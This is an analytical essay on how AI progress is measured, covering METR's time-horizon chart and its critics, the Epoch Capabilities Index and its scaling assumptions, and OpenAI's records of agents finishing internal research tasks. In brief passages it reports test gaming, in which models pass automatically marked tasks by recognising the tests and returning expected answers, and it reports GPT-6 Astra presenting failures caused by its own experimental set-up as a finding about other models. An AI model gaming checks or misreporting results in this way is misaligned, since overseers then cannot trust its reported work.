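METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic test of success. Most jobs have neither, and they involve other people, unwritten knowledge and unstated goals. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier ones. METR later found that models did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

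The horizon also varies greatly between kinds of work. Using the same method, METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that involve viewing and clicking on a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At those ratios, a model with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only 7 to 18 minutes for screen work. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within programming, a task's length doesn't always predict how well models do. OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs and found no correlation between their success rate and a job's price, which should reflect the hours involved, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

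METR replies that the horizons in other kinds of work have also grown exponentially, though from different starting levels. If so, the chart is better evidence about the pace of progress than about what a model can do in a particular workplace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam disputes even the pace, using records of real tasks inside OpenAI and Google.

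### Half right

Gary Marcus was among the first to object that succeeding half the time is a low standard. METR has never recommended giving a model every job shorter than its horizon, and Kwa notes that some jobs are worth automating only if the success rate is 98 per cent or more. METR uses 50 per cent because it can measure that level best. To estimate a 99 per cent horizon, it would need about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1 per cent of them. If errors made 2 per cent of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98 per cent, and its 99 per cent horizon would be zero.

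A high-reliability horizon calculated from a curve depends on which curve one chooses. For a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, Ord's formula gives a 99 per cent horizon of about 10 minutes, while a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 gives less than 4 minutes. The published 80 per cent horizons also depend on the choice of curve, though less so. The logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. As a result, improvement on hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower a model's 80 per cent horizon.

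METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trend at 50 per cent, because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have risen together. The 80 per cent horizon would then stay a fixed number of doublings behind the 50 per cent horizon. If it is one-fifth as long and both double every four months, then in a little over nine months models would have an 80 per cent chance of completing a task that they have a 50 per cent chance of completing today.

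A 50 per cent success rate is more useful when the work is easy to check. If a program fails its tests, the user can discard it and try again. GPT-5's results suggest that retrying has a limit, since it helps only with the third of tasks on which the model's results varied. If checking the work takes an expert as long as doing it, a model that is right half the time saves no time. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

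### Training for the test

*How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could score higher on the chart by collecting many machine-learning and cybersecurity problems and training a model on them. The post says AI companies already concentrate on these skills for commercial reasons, as OpenAI openly does with its Codex models, though it doesn't accuse any of them of doing so for the sake of the chart. It concludes that progress on the chart is unlikely to carry over to work the companies haven't concentrated on.

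Kwa largely concedes in a note that METR's test overstates models' abilities because developers already train heavily on tasks that a computer can mark. To avoid this, METR would have to write more realistic exercises than the developers do. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which stops developers from training on those exact tasks but not on similar ones.

Automatic marking also lets a model pass without doing the task, for example by writing a program that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. Metavert reports that when reviewers examined the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours, they found at least 16 per cent to be illegitimate. At that rate, a model that seems to succeed half the time has a true success rate of no more than 42 per cent. METR's reviewers can correct the scores in the cases they catch.

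Companies that train a model to do long programming tasks do get a model that can do them, and their customers benefit. The criticism is that the chart can't show whether a model has improved at anything else. Testing that requires tasks that are hard to mark automatically, and METR added some in its next version.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published a new version of the chart with a report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new test includes tasks that take people far longer than any in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly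 every 3.6 months.

A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, compared with roughly threefold under the original trend. At about 110 days, this doubling time lies between those that version 1.1 gave for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so it isn't a fresh acceleration. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) misstates the original chart's doubling time as four months instead of seven, which makes the pace look almost constant.

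The longer tasks make human times even harder to measure, because paying several experts to spend weeks on one exercise is very expensive. Most of the human times in the new test are estimates, so the working-week figure depends more on METR's judgement of how long the tasks would take than the one-hour figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

METR also gave models tasks that matter for AI research but have no automatic test. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful for their own research. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results support the criticism that the main chart overstates how well models do at work that requires judgement.

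Models made some progress on the same tasks. A year earlier METR had rated the best evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and it rated those of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above" it. But two ratings on a few tasks are too few to show a trend, and nobody can yet estimate a doubling time for judgement. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who in 2024 had criticized forecasts based on scaling, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on them.

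### How the extrapolations fared

Kwa and colleagues extended the seven-month trend and predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month, if the results carried over to real work. Kwa later specified 2030 and defined a month as 167 working hours. So far the prediction looks too cautious for tasks of the kind METR uses. A doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025 would have led to 8 hours by November 2026, but the leading models reach about 40 hours on the new test. Getting from there to 167 hours would take two more doublings, or about seven months at the recent pace and fourteen at the old one.

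Forecasts of much faster growth were less accurate at first. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt recalled thinking there were reasonably good arguments for very rapid progress that year, which might have brought the horizon to 8 hours by August. GPT-5, which had just come out, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024, and concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

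*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumed that each doubling would take less time than the one before. In the discussion under tdo's post, a commenter reading the chart put the scenario's 80 per cent horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and the commenter couldn't see how any model would do eight times better that year, and none did. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about an hour, though some models reached 3 to 4 hours later that year. The scenario's date was off by months rather than years, which is one reason people on both sides of the argument still cite it.

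*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes an error in the opposite direction. On 14 January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted what the longest 50 per cent horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was then about 5 hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

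Five weeks later METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6. Even the corrected figure of 12 hours was halfway to Cotra's middle estimate, with ten months to go. If it kept doubling every seven months, as in the older trend, it would reach 32 hours by December. At the faster pace since 2023, it would reach about 60. By early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative, but she warned against taking the 12 hours literally because the 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The working week that METR reported in November is about the level Cotra had given a one-in-five chance of being exceeded.

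Cotra and the AI 2027 forecasters started from the same chart and differed mostly in how they assumed the doubling time would change. That assumption matters more the further ahead one looks. Kwa notes that in the AI Futures Project's later forecasting model, changing the one number that sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling gets can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. The chart provides very little evidence about that number, because its effect would show most clearly in the longest tasks, where METR has the fewest human timings.

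## The dispute over what the vertical axis measures

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 ten weeks after Opus 4.5. The new model scored 5 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an ordinary increase, but its time horizon on METR's chart was 12 hours, up from just under 5. Over several years, the index rises in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizons, plotted on a linear axis, stay near zero until 2024 and then climb steeply.

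Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that these are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability. Figures for a few models support the first half of this:

| Model | Index score | Time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126 | 4 minutes | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 142 | 1 hour | 3.9 |
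| o3 | 147 | 2 hours 1 minute | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | 4 hours 53 minutes | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 7.5 |

The step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 covers 60 per cent of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 when measured in minutes, but only 17 per cent when measured in either doublings or index points. Such a close match between doublings and index points is partly luck, but the relationship holds more widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that a straight line fits the relationship between capability scores and the logarithm of the horizon fairly well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). When the index was new, Epoch AI estimated that one doubling of the horizon corresponded to roughly 5 index points.

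### Order, distance and zero

Calling one model better than another requires only a ranking. Saying that progress is faster than last year requires an interval scale, on which every unit is the same size, as with degrees Celsius. Calling a model "twice as capable" also requires a true zero, which neither Celsius nor the Epoch index has.

Suppose that the best model answers 50 per cent of a mathematics test correctly in one year, 75 per cent in the next and 90 per cent in the year after. There are several ways to put these results on an axis:

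| Year | Per cent correct | Odds (right answers per wrong one) | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 75 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 90 | 9 | 2.2 |

The yearly gain falls from 25 to 15 in percentage points, rises from 2 to 6 in odds, and stays at 1.1 in log odds. Whether progress is slowing, speeding up or steady therefore depends on the scale. All three columns put the models in the same order, and the test results don't show which column is proportional to mathematical ability.

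Games are a partial exception. If a chess player's strength doubles on a suitable scale, so do their odds of beating any opponent, and being good at chess is nearly the same thing as winning. But being good at mathematics involves more than answering a particular set of questions. If I get 6 out of 10 on a test and you get 4, I'm probably better at mathematics than you, but it would be silly to call me 50 per cent better.

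Lizka Vaintrob's earlier post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* traces the trouble to how people assemble benchmarks. Designers choose how many tasks to include at each level of difficulty, which stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. FrontierMath, for example, has 300 problems, so a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved. That could reflect a real advance in mathematics, or one new skill that applies to 60 similar problems. Even the ranking of models can be unclear, because one may solve more of the easier problems and another more of the hardest.

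### Intervals by assumption

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses log odds, adjusted for each benchmark's slope, so its equal intervals come from the logistic curve rather than the data. Epoch AI acknowledges that other things people care about may not change linearly with the index.

Another S-shaped curve would fit about as well and would change the size of some steps. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because the overall upward trend would remain. Index scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order.

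He is more worried by the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. It implies that a rise from 50 to 75 per cent represents the same gain in capability as one from 75 to 90, whether the questions are about chess, science or programming. If the assumption is wrong, progress could be speeding up or slowing down while the index rises steadily, depending on how the newer benchmarks differ from the older ones.

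Researchers could rely less on the assumption about shape in two ways, both with drawbacks. They could try to build a set of benchmarks with identical slopes, so that each added point of capability changed the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on all of them. The units would then be equal, but they would measure only the ability to answer benchmark questions. Or researchers could drop the assumption, but the data would then determine only the order of the models.

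### Six percentage points per doubling

METR's axis looks safer because minutes have a true zero and equal units. But Lewis points out that a model's horizon is close to an exponential function of its raw score, the share of METR's tasks that it completes. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points. On METR's original test, the results for three models were:

| Model | Tasks completed | Time horizon |
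|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66% | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 138 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 289 minutes |

The horizon tripled from o3 to Opus 4.5, while the raw score rose by 9 points. Someone who saw only the scores might think that seven months of heavy investment had achieved little.

We can roughly derive the 6 points from the design of the test. The current version has about 230 tasks, which take a person from one second to more than 20 hours, a range of about 16 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6 per cent of them, and a model that doubled its horizon would complete about another 6 per cent of the test. The real tasks aren't spread so evenly, but the estimate is close.

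Why would the time people need grow exponentially while scores grow in a straight line? Lewis suggests that it is a fact about people. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs by a constant, then

time needed ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

A person with less ability takes longer on every task by the same factor. Psychologists have found similar patterns in human response times, from simple reactions to untimed online tests. If this account is right, AI capability could rise by the same amount every year and METR's chart would still show exponential growth.

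When a forum reader made a similar argument, one of the chart's developers replied that the exponential relationship matches everyday experience. For example, getting groceries consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. A task one level up contains several tasks from the level below, so it takes several times as long. This is a good reason to expect task times to grow exponentially with each level, but it also fits Lewis's suggestion, because the levels go up one at a time.

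He then considers what would follow if minutes measured capability directly. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719, so the 426-minute gain from one version update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The midpoint between GPT-2 and GPT-5.4 would be roughly o3.

The 719-minute estimate is uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 at 431 minutes without the publicly available tasks, and other reasonable success curves lower recent horizons by up to 35 per cent. With either change, the last step would no longer exceed all earlier progress. But the argument still holds, because in any exponential series each doubling adds as much as everything before it.

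METR doesn't equate minutes with capability either. The developer who gave the grocery example wouldn't be surprised if doubling the horizon made work on very long tasks only about 1.2 times as fast. If every doubling had that effect, ten doublings would multiply the horizon by 1,024 but make the work only about six times as fast.

### Did the ruler bend in 2024?

Both measures show progress speeding up abruptly in 2024, which is harder to attribute to the choice of axis than a gradual curve would be. Smoothly stretching an axis can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't create or remove a sharp corner. If the index rises by 6 points a year before a corner and 14 after it, a smooth stretch multiplies both slopes at the corner by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. The corner could be an artefact only if the axis's scale changed abruptly at the same place.

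Lewis proposes that this happened to both measures. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Their slopes average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks, so they separate models more sharply. The explanation also requires the newer benchmarks to measure a different mix of skills. Steeper slopes alone don't bend the trend, because the index adjusts for each benchmark's estimated slope.

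If models gained 16 points a year in reasoning and 4 in everything else, with no change of pace, an index that gave reasoning a sixth of the weight would rise by 6 points a year, and one that gave it five sixths would rise by 14. Epoch AI reports these two rates for non-reasoning and reasoning models, respectively. A change in the tests could therefore produce the whole speed-up, but in this example the weight of reasoning would have to grow fivefold.

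METR's test similarly combines 66 very short tasks, each a single step that takes a person seconds, with a larger set of longer ones. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time would finish a task of 50 such steps 36 per cent of the time. If its reliability rose to 99 per cent, its score would rise by one percentage point on single steps but by 24 on the 50-step task. Steady progress could therefore look slow while models were still working through the short tasks, then appear to speed up suddenly when they reached the longer ones.

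One result in METR's analysis fits this. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50 per cent at a shorter task length. Lewis's explanation is that short and long tasks need different slopes, so a single curve can only be a compromise. METR's is that models occasionally fail even trivial tasks, and a logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability.

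WeirdML, the coding test on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, is also consistent with this explanation, because it is a single benchmark with a fairly gentle slope and so has no join. But it has too few results from before reasoning models to be strong evidence either way.

The timing fits METR's chart less well. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, so the best models had already moved beyond tasks that take seconds. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration on METR's chart to October 2024, 19 months later. That acceleration was 40 per cent, compared with 90 per cent on the index in April.

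Epoch AI ruled out more frequent releases, which can make progress look faster, as the explanation for the acceleration. It repeated its comparison with values filled in for the days between releases, and the acceleration remained. This doesn't address a change in the mix of benchmarks. One of Lewis's readers suggested scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model. Lewis expects that this would weaken the acceleration only mildly. This fits poorly with his account, since removing the newest benchmarks should remove much of their effect. The rescoring wouldn't be decisive, because a benchmark from late 2024 is older than a model from 2025 and may already favour reasoning.

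The artefact account is therefore possible but unproven. Reasoning models appeared at about the same time, and they could have caused a real speed-up in progress while also prompting people to write harder reasoning tests. Lewis's argument does weaken the common practice of using one measure to confirm the other, because their agreement is weaker evidence if both moved from easier tests to reasoning tests as the models improved. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* found that a bent line fits METR's data better than a straight one, raised the concern that METR's method might be responsible, and looked for another benchmark that could show the same change. *METR Time Horizons* used the Epoch index as a sanity check.

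### Time as a unit in its own right

The best defence of METR's axis is that people care about time itself. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and a model that can do a day's work on its own has uses that a model limited to ten-minute jobs doesn't. Vaintrob, who distrusts most benchmark scores, makes an exception for time horizons because they estimate a real quantity.

But the length of a task depends on who does it. Lewis notes that METR's engineers were about ten times faster than hired professionals on tasks that came from maintaining METR's code. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether time is a good measure of ability even among people. Isaac Newton and James Watt were unusually productive, but it is hard to see how the "time horizon" of their minds would explain their productivity. The defence works best if the chart measures hours of a particular kind of work by a particular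 kind of worker, which is roughly how METR describes it.

Other defenders point out that the exponential trend doesn't depend on METR's choice of curve. *How to game the METR plot* quotes a reply that gets a similar trend from a crude alternative. In 2026 METR tried about a dozen ways of relating success to task length. For Opus 4.6, the most sensitive case, the reasonable ones gave 50 per cent horizons within a factor of about 1.5 of each other. This answers critics who blame the logistic curve, but it doesn't answer Lewis, because all these methods still measure the result in minutes.

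The shape of the trend is uncertain even when the vertical axis is measured in minutes. METR found that an exponential fitted the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. But *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to data from the newer version of the test and found that they matched past results equally well but gave very different forecasts.

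The chart's developers also deny that their method guaranteed an exponential. They chose tasks to span a very wide range of lengths. Many other benchmarks cover a narrower range, and on some of them the time people need poorly predicts how difficult a task is for models. This is a fair reply to the claim that the method would produce an exponential from any data. The range of tasks largely determines how many percentage points a model must gain for its horizon to double, but not how quickly models gain them. If models had stopped improving in 2024, the horizon would have stopped growing too.

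A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* thought the index was a better guide to pace than METR's time horizon because it draws on more, and more varied, data than METR's programming tasks. If progress is linear, the commenter argued, the index is much more likely to show it as linear than the logarithm of the horizon is. More data reduces noise and the influence of any one skill, but it can't show that the index's units are equal, since even a thousand benchmarks could share the same distortion.

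Some conclusions don't depend on the axis having equal units. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on all the axes, and a model either can or can't prove a given theorem. Lewis adds that people can often compare large gaps without a precise scale. In his example, the United States is less democratic than Iceland, but the gap between the United States and North Korea is obviously much bigger. Similarly, it is reasonable to say that the advance from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 was bigger than the one from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 without knowing how many times bigger.

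### Intelligence tests and thermometers

Psychologists have faced this problem for a century. In a classical IQ test, they rank people by their scores and then assign numbers so that the results form a bell curve with an average of 100. This method makes the step from 85 to 100 equal to the step from 130 to 145, but no experiment has shown that the two steps represent equal differences in intelligence. The psychologist Joel Michell has criticized the field for assuming that the traits it measures are quantities at all.

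The closest parallel to the Epoch index is a scale that measures schoolchildren's progress over many years. A seven-year-old and a sixteen-year-old can't usefully take the same mathematics test, so researchers link a series of overlapping tests. Depending on the method, progress can appear to speed up or slow down with age, and there is little evidence to settle which is right. A test of human ability may have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers, whereas the index has only around 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

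Temperature is a more hopeful precedent. Early thermometers measured the expansion of a liquid, but mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently. Two thermometers that agreed at a pair of fixed points could disagree in between, and comparing them couldn't show which was right. Mercury also freezes, and alcohol boils, at temperatures people wanted to measure. Instruments and theory gradually improved each other, and in the nineteenth century thermodynamics provided a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. The scale can be defined by the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in to the heat it gives off, because that ratio depends only on the two temperatures the engine runs between.

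Lewis thinks AI could follow the same path but doubts that it will soon. People agreed fairly well about what was hot and cold before they had thermometers, but they disagree sharply about how capable AI is. Most liquids expand nearly in proportion to temperature, so the early scales were only slightly wrong, whereas minutes and index points are related exponentially. AI also lacks fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water, because the benchmarks keep changing along with the models. On the other hand, models don't get tired, and researchers can reset them and repeat an experiment exactly, which they can't do with people. Researchers have also found laws that relate training compute to how well a model predicts text, though nobody has yet shown that these laws give a unit of capability.

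### Is money the least bad measure?

Until there is such a theory, Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary. Money has a true zero and a unit people understand. People can't tell offhand whether an index score of 300 should worry them, but they know that a doubling of unemployment should. The amount customers will pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement, though not how much more capable the model is. Vaintrob also prefers data on use, investment and economic effects, while acknowledging that they are slower to arrive and harder to measure.

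Lewis admits that these measures conflict. AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, while effects on employment are hard to detect. Revenue can be misleading if companies sell below cost or buy from each other with borrowed money. Economic effects can lag far behind capability because businesses need time to change how they work.

His proposal is a sound way to measure how much AI matters to the economy, but it is much less useful for settling the original dispute over whether models are improving faster than before. A growth rate in dollars is well defined, but it reflects price, marketing and habit as well as capability. If a company halves its price and its customers use twice as much, its revenue stays the same. If it adds a better interface to an old model, its revenue may jump even though the model is no more capable.

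Lewis recommends using narrower evidence for narrower questions. Someone who wants to know whether AI has become a serious cybersecurity risk can look at recorded attacks, newly reported software flaws, insurance premiums and tests of models' hacking skills. Each of these measures has problems, but none requires a unit of general capability.

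## AI work on real tasks inside companies

When an employee gives a job to an AI agent, the company can record whether the agent finished it, without needing a unit of general capability. OpenAI and Google now publish such records for their own researchers. These researchers are not typical employees, because they know the models better than almost anyone and much of their work is programming. But if progress on benchmarks carries over to real work, it should show up in their work first.

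### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

On 18 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

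The human times are estimated rather than measured. OpenAI had explained its method in a September report covering January to July. An "agentic classifier", itself an AI system, judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a definite outcome.

Leaving out tasks with no clear outcome could matter a lot. If 40 of every 100 tasks had no clear outcome and agents succeeded on 46 per cent of the other 60, the true success rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 28 to 68 per cent. Tasks with a clear outcome are also the most similar to benchmark tasks, so the published rates may overstate how often agents succeed.

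However, "without help" is a strict condition. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so the success rate with help allowed was more than double the rate without it. This is how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern", even though agents working alone still fail most half-day tasks. The company defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it doesn't specify how much direction is allowed.

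Coding agents' success depends heavily on the task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the software that runs finished models for users. An overall average can therefore rise because researchers delegate a different mix of tasks. If monitoring grew from 10 to 40 per cent of delegated tasks and writing this software made up the rest, the average would rise from 30 to 47 per cent without any improvement in the agents.

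OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, which could have raised or lowered the success rate. It would have risen if researchers learned what agents were good at and stopped giving them tasks they were bound to fail. It would have fallen if researchers trusted better agents with harder tasks. The September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which favours the second possibility. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. None of these rates applies to the work that researchers kept for themselves. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of the text that agents produced.

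Use of the agents has grown faster than their success rate. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents now finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks*, reports use of up to $23,000 a day. On average, each researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. Asked hypothetically, the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents.

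Running time and spending measure effort rather than results, since an agent that makes no progress for a day still adds to both. OpenAI's more persuasive evidence comes from how researchers get technical help. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them, while posts in a main technical support channel also declined. Agents seem to have taken over much of this troubleshooting.

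### Minutes instead of hours

Three days after OpenAI's report, Ramez Naam compared these records with the benchmark charts. METR hadn't measured every model involved, so Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons. The best model available on 1 September 2026 had a converted horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's records and 177 times the horizon in Google's records from the Gemini 4 Argon model card, implying horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes respectively.

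The two October success rates are enough for a rough check of the OpenAI figure, using the same logistic curve as METR:

1. The middles of the two bands, on a logarithmic scale, are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, exactly one doubling apart.
2. The log odds of success are ln(0.46 ÷ 0.54) = −0.16 in the shorter band and ln(0.35 ÷ 0.65) = −0.62 in the longer one. Each doubling of length therefore costs 0.46.
3. An 80 per cent success rate has log odds of 1.39, which is 1.55 above the shorter band's value. At 0.46 per doubling, that is about 3.4 doublings.
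4. Halving 2.8 hours 3.4 times gives about 16 minutes, and 26.7 hours is roughly 100 times as long.

The exact ratio is sensitive to small changes in the data, because an 80 per cent success rate lies far outside the data used here. If the success rate in the longer band were 33 per cent instead of 35, the horizon would be 24 minutes and the ratio 67. At 37 per cent, the horizon would be under 10 minutes and the ratio about 170. All of these horizons are still far shorter than a full day's work.

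The same calculation for March gives a more surprising result:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's records | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizon at 80 per cent success barely grew, which fits Naam's finding that from June to October it grew much more slowly than the charts predict. But the horizon at 50 per cent doubled about every five months, within the range on METR's chart. The benchmark trend seems to appear in OpenAI's work, though with much shorter horizons and only for jobs where frequent failure is acceptable. Part of this growth may come from the change in what researchers delegated.

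### Three objections to the comparison

Naam responds to three criticisms, first that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. Converting index scores to time horizons does add error. Epoch AI's early estimate is that the horizon doubles with every 5 index points, so a score 5 points too high would double Naam's ratio. METR's own 80 per cent horizons for some 2026 models are only 3 to 4 hours, 15 to 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. OpenAI's researchers had newer models than those by October, so a fair ratio is probably higher.

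Naam also gives ratios for matched models, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. These summarize the gap better than 133 and 177 because they don't compare the best model anywhere with whatever a company's staff were using. Even by these ratios, a benchmark horizon of more than six hours corresponds to about ten minutes at work.

Another criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. There is little support for this in the index, where the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tied in November. Anthropic's internal work could still be different, but Naam uses little or no data from the company because it hasn't released records as detailed as OpenAI's.

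The last objection is that some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible. METR removes faulty tasks from its test, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix an experiment that can't work or use a file it has no permission to open. If a fifth of tasks were impossible at every length, an agent would have to complete all the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Leaving out that fifth would raise the October success rates to 57.5 and 43.75 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon would then be 44 minutes instead of 16, and 26.7 hours would be 36 times as long as that horizon instead of about 100 times. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

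METR's and OpenAI's hours may also not be comparable. METR times people who are new to the software, and they can take ten times as long as someone who knows it well. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, an hour in its records may represent far more work than an hour on METR's chart. At 50 per cent success, the leading models complete tasks of 40 hours on METR's latest test, 18 times the 2.2 hours in OpenAI's records. A difference of up to tenfold in human speed could explain much of that gap.

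It would not explain why the gap is so much wider at 80 per cent. In the October records, success rises slowly as tasks get shorter, so agents evidently fail many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. Naam's own explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can mark, so they end up with clear-cut ones, while real work is messier.

### Work that has to satisfy a colleague

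Epoch AI has looked more closely at where AI models' work goes wrong. In its Epoch Automation Reports, it gives models jobs that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and judges the results by the standards it applies to people. Like employees, the models have to find the relevant background and use tools. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

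Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it, so the result is still a failure. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis and worse on those that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, while a staff designer made a simple one.

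GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Somebody has to notice that the set-up caused such a result, because a program that checks whether the experiment ran to the end would not catch it.

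In interviews, OpenAI's researchers made similar complaints, criticizing the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

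Epoch AI repeated its test in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Hong, none met the standard for an employee.

This result partly reflects how Epoch AI chooses tasks. It had dropped one job, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work. If a test keeps removing the jobs that models can do, models will keep failing it, however much of the organization's work they now do.

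The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, that a paid professional has already completed to the client's satisfaction. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects when the test came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 per cent. The newer models also had better supporting software, so the models alone may not account for the whole sixfold rise.

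An agent can do fairly good work on each part of a job and still have success rates this low. Suppose a client has ten requirements and rejects the project if any one is missing. An agent that meets each requirement 65 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would meet all ten in only about one project in 74. To meet all ten half the time, it would need to meet each one 93 per cent of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why acceptance can stay low for years and then rise quickly as reliability improves.

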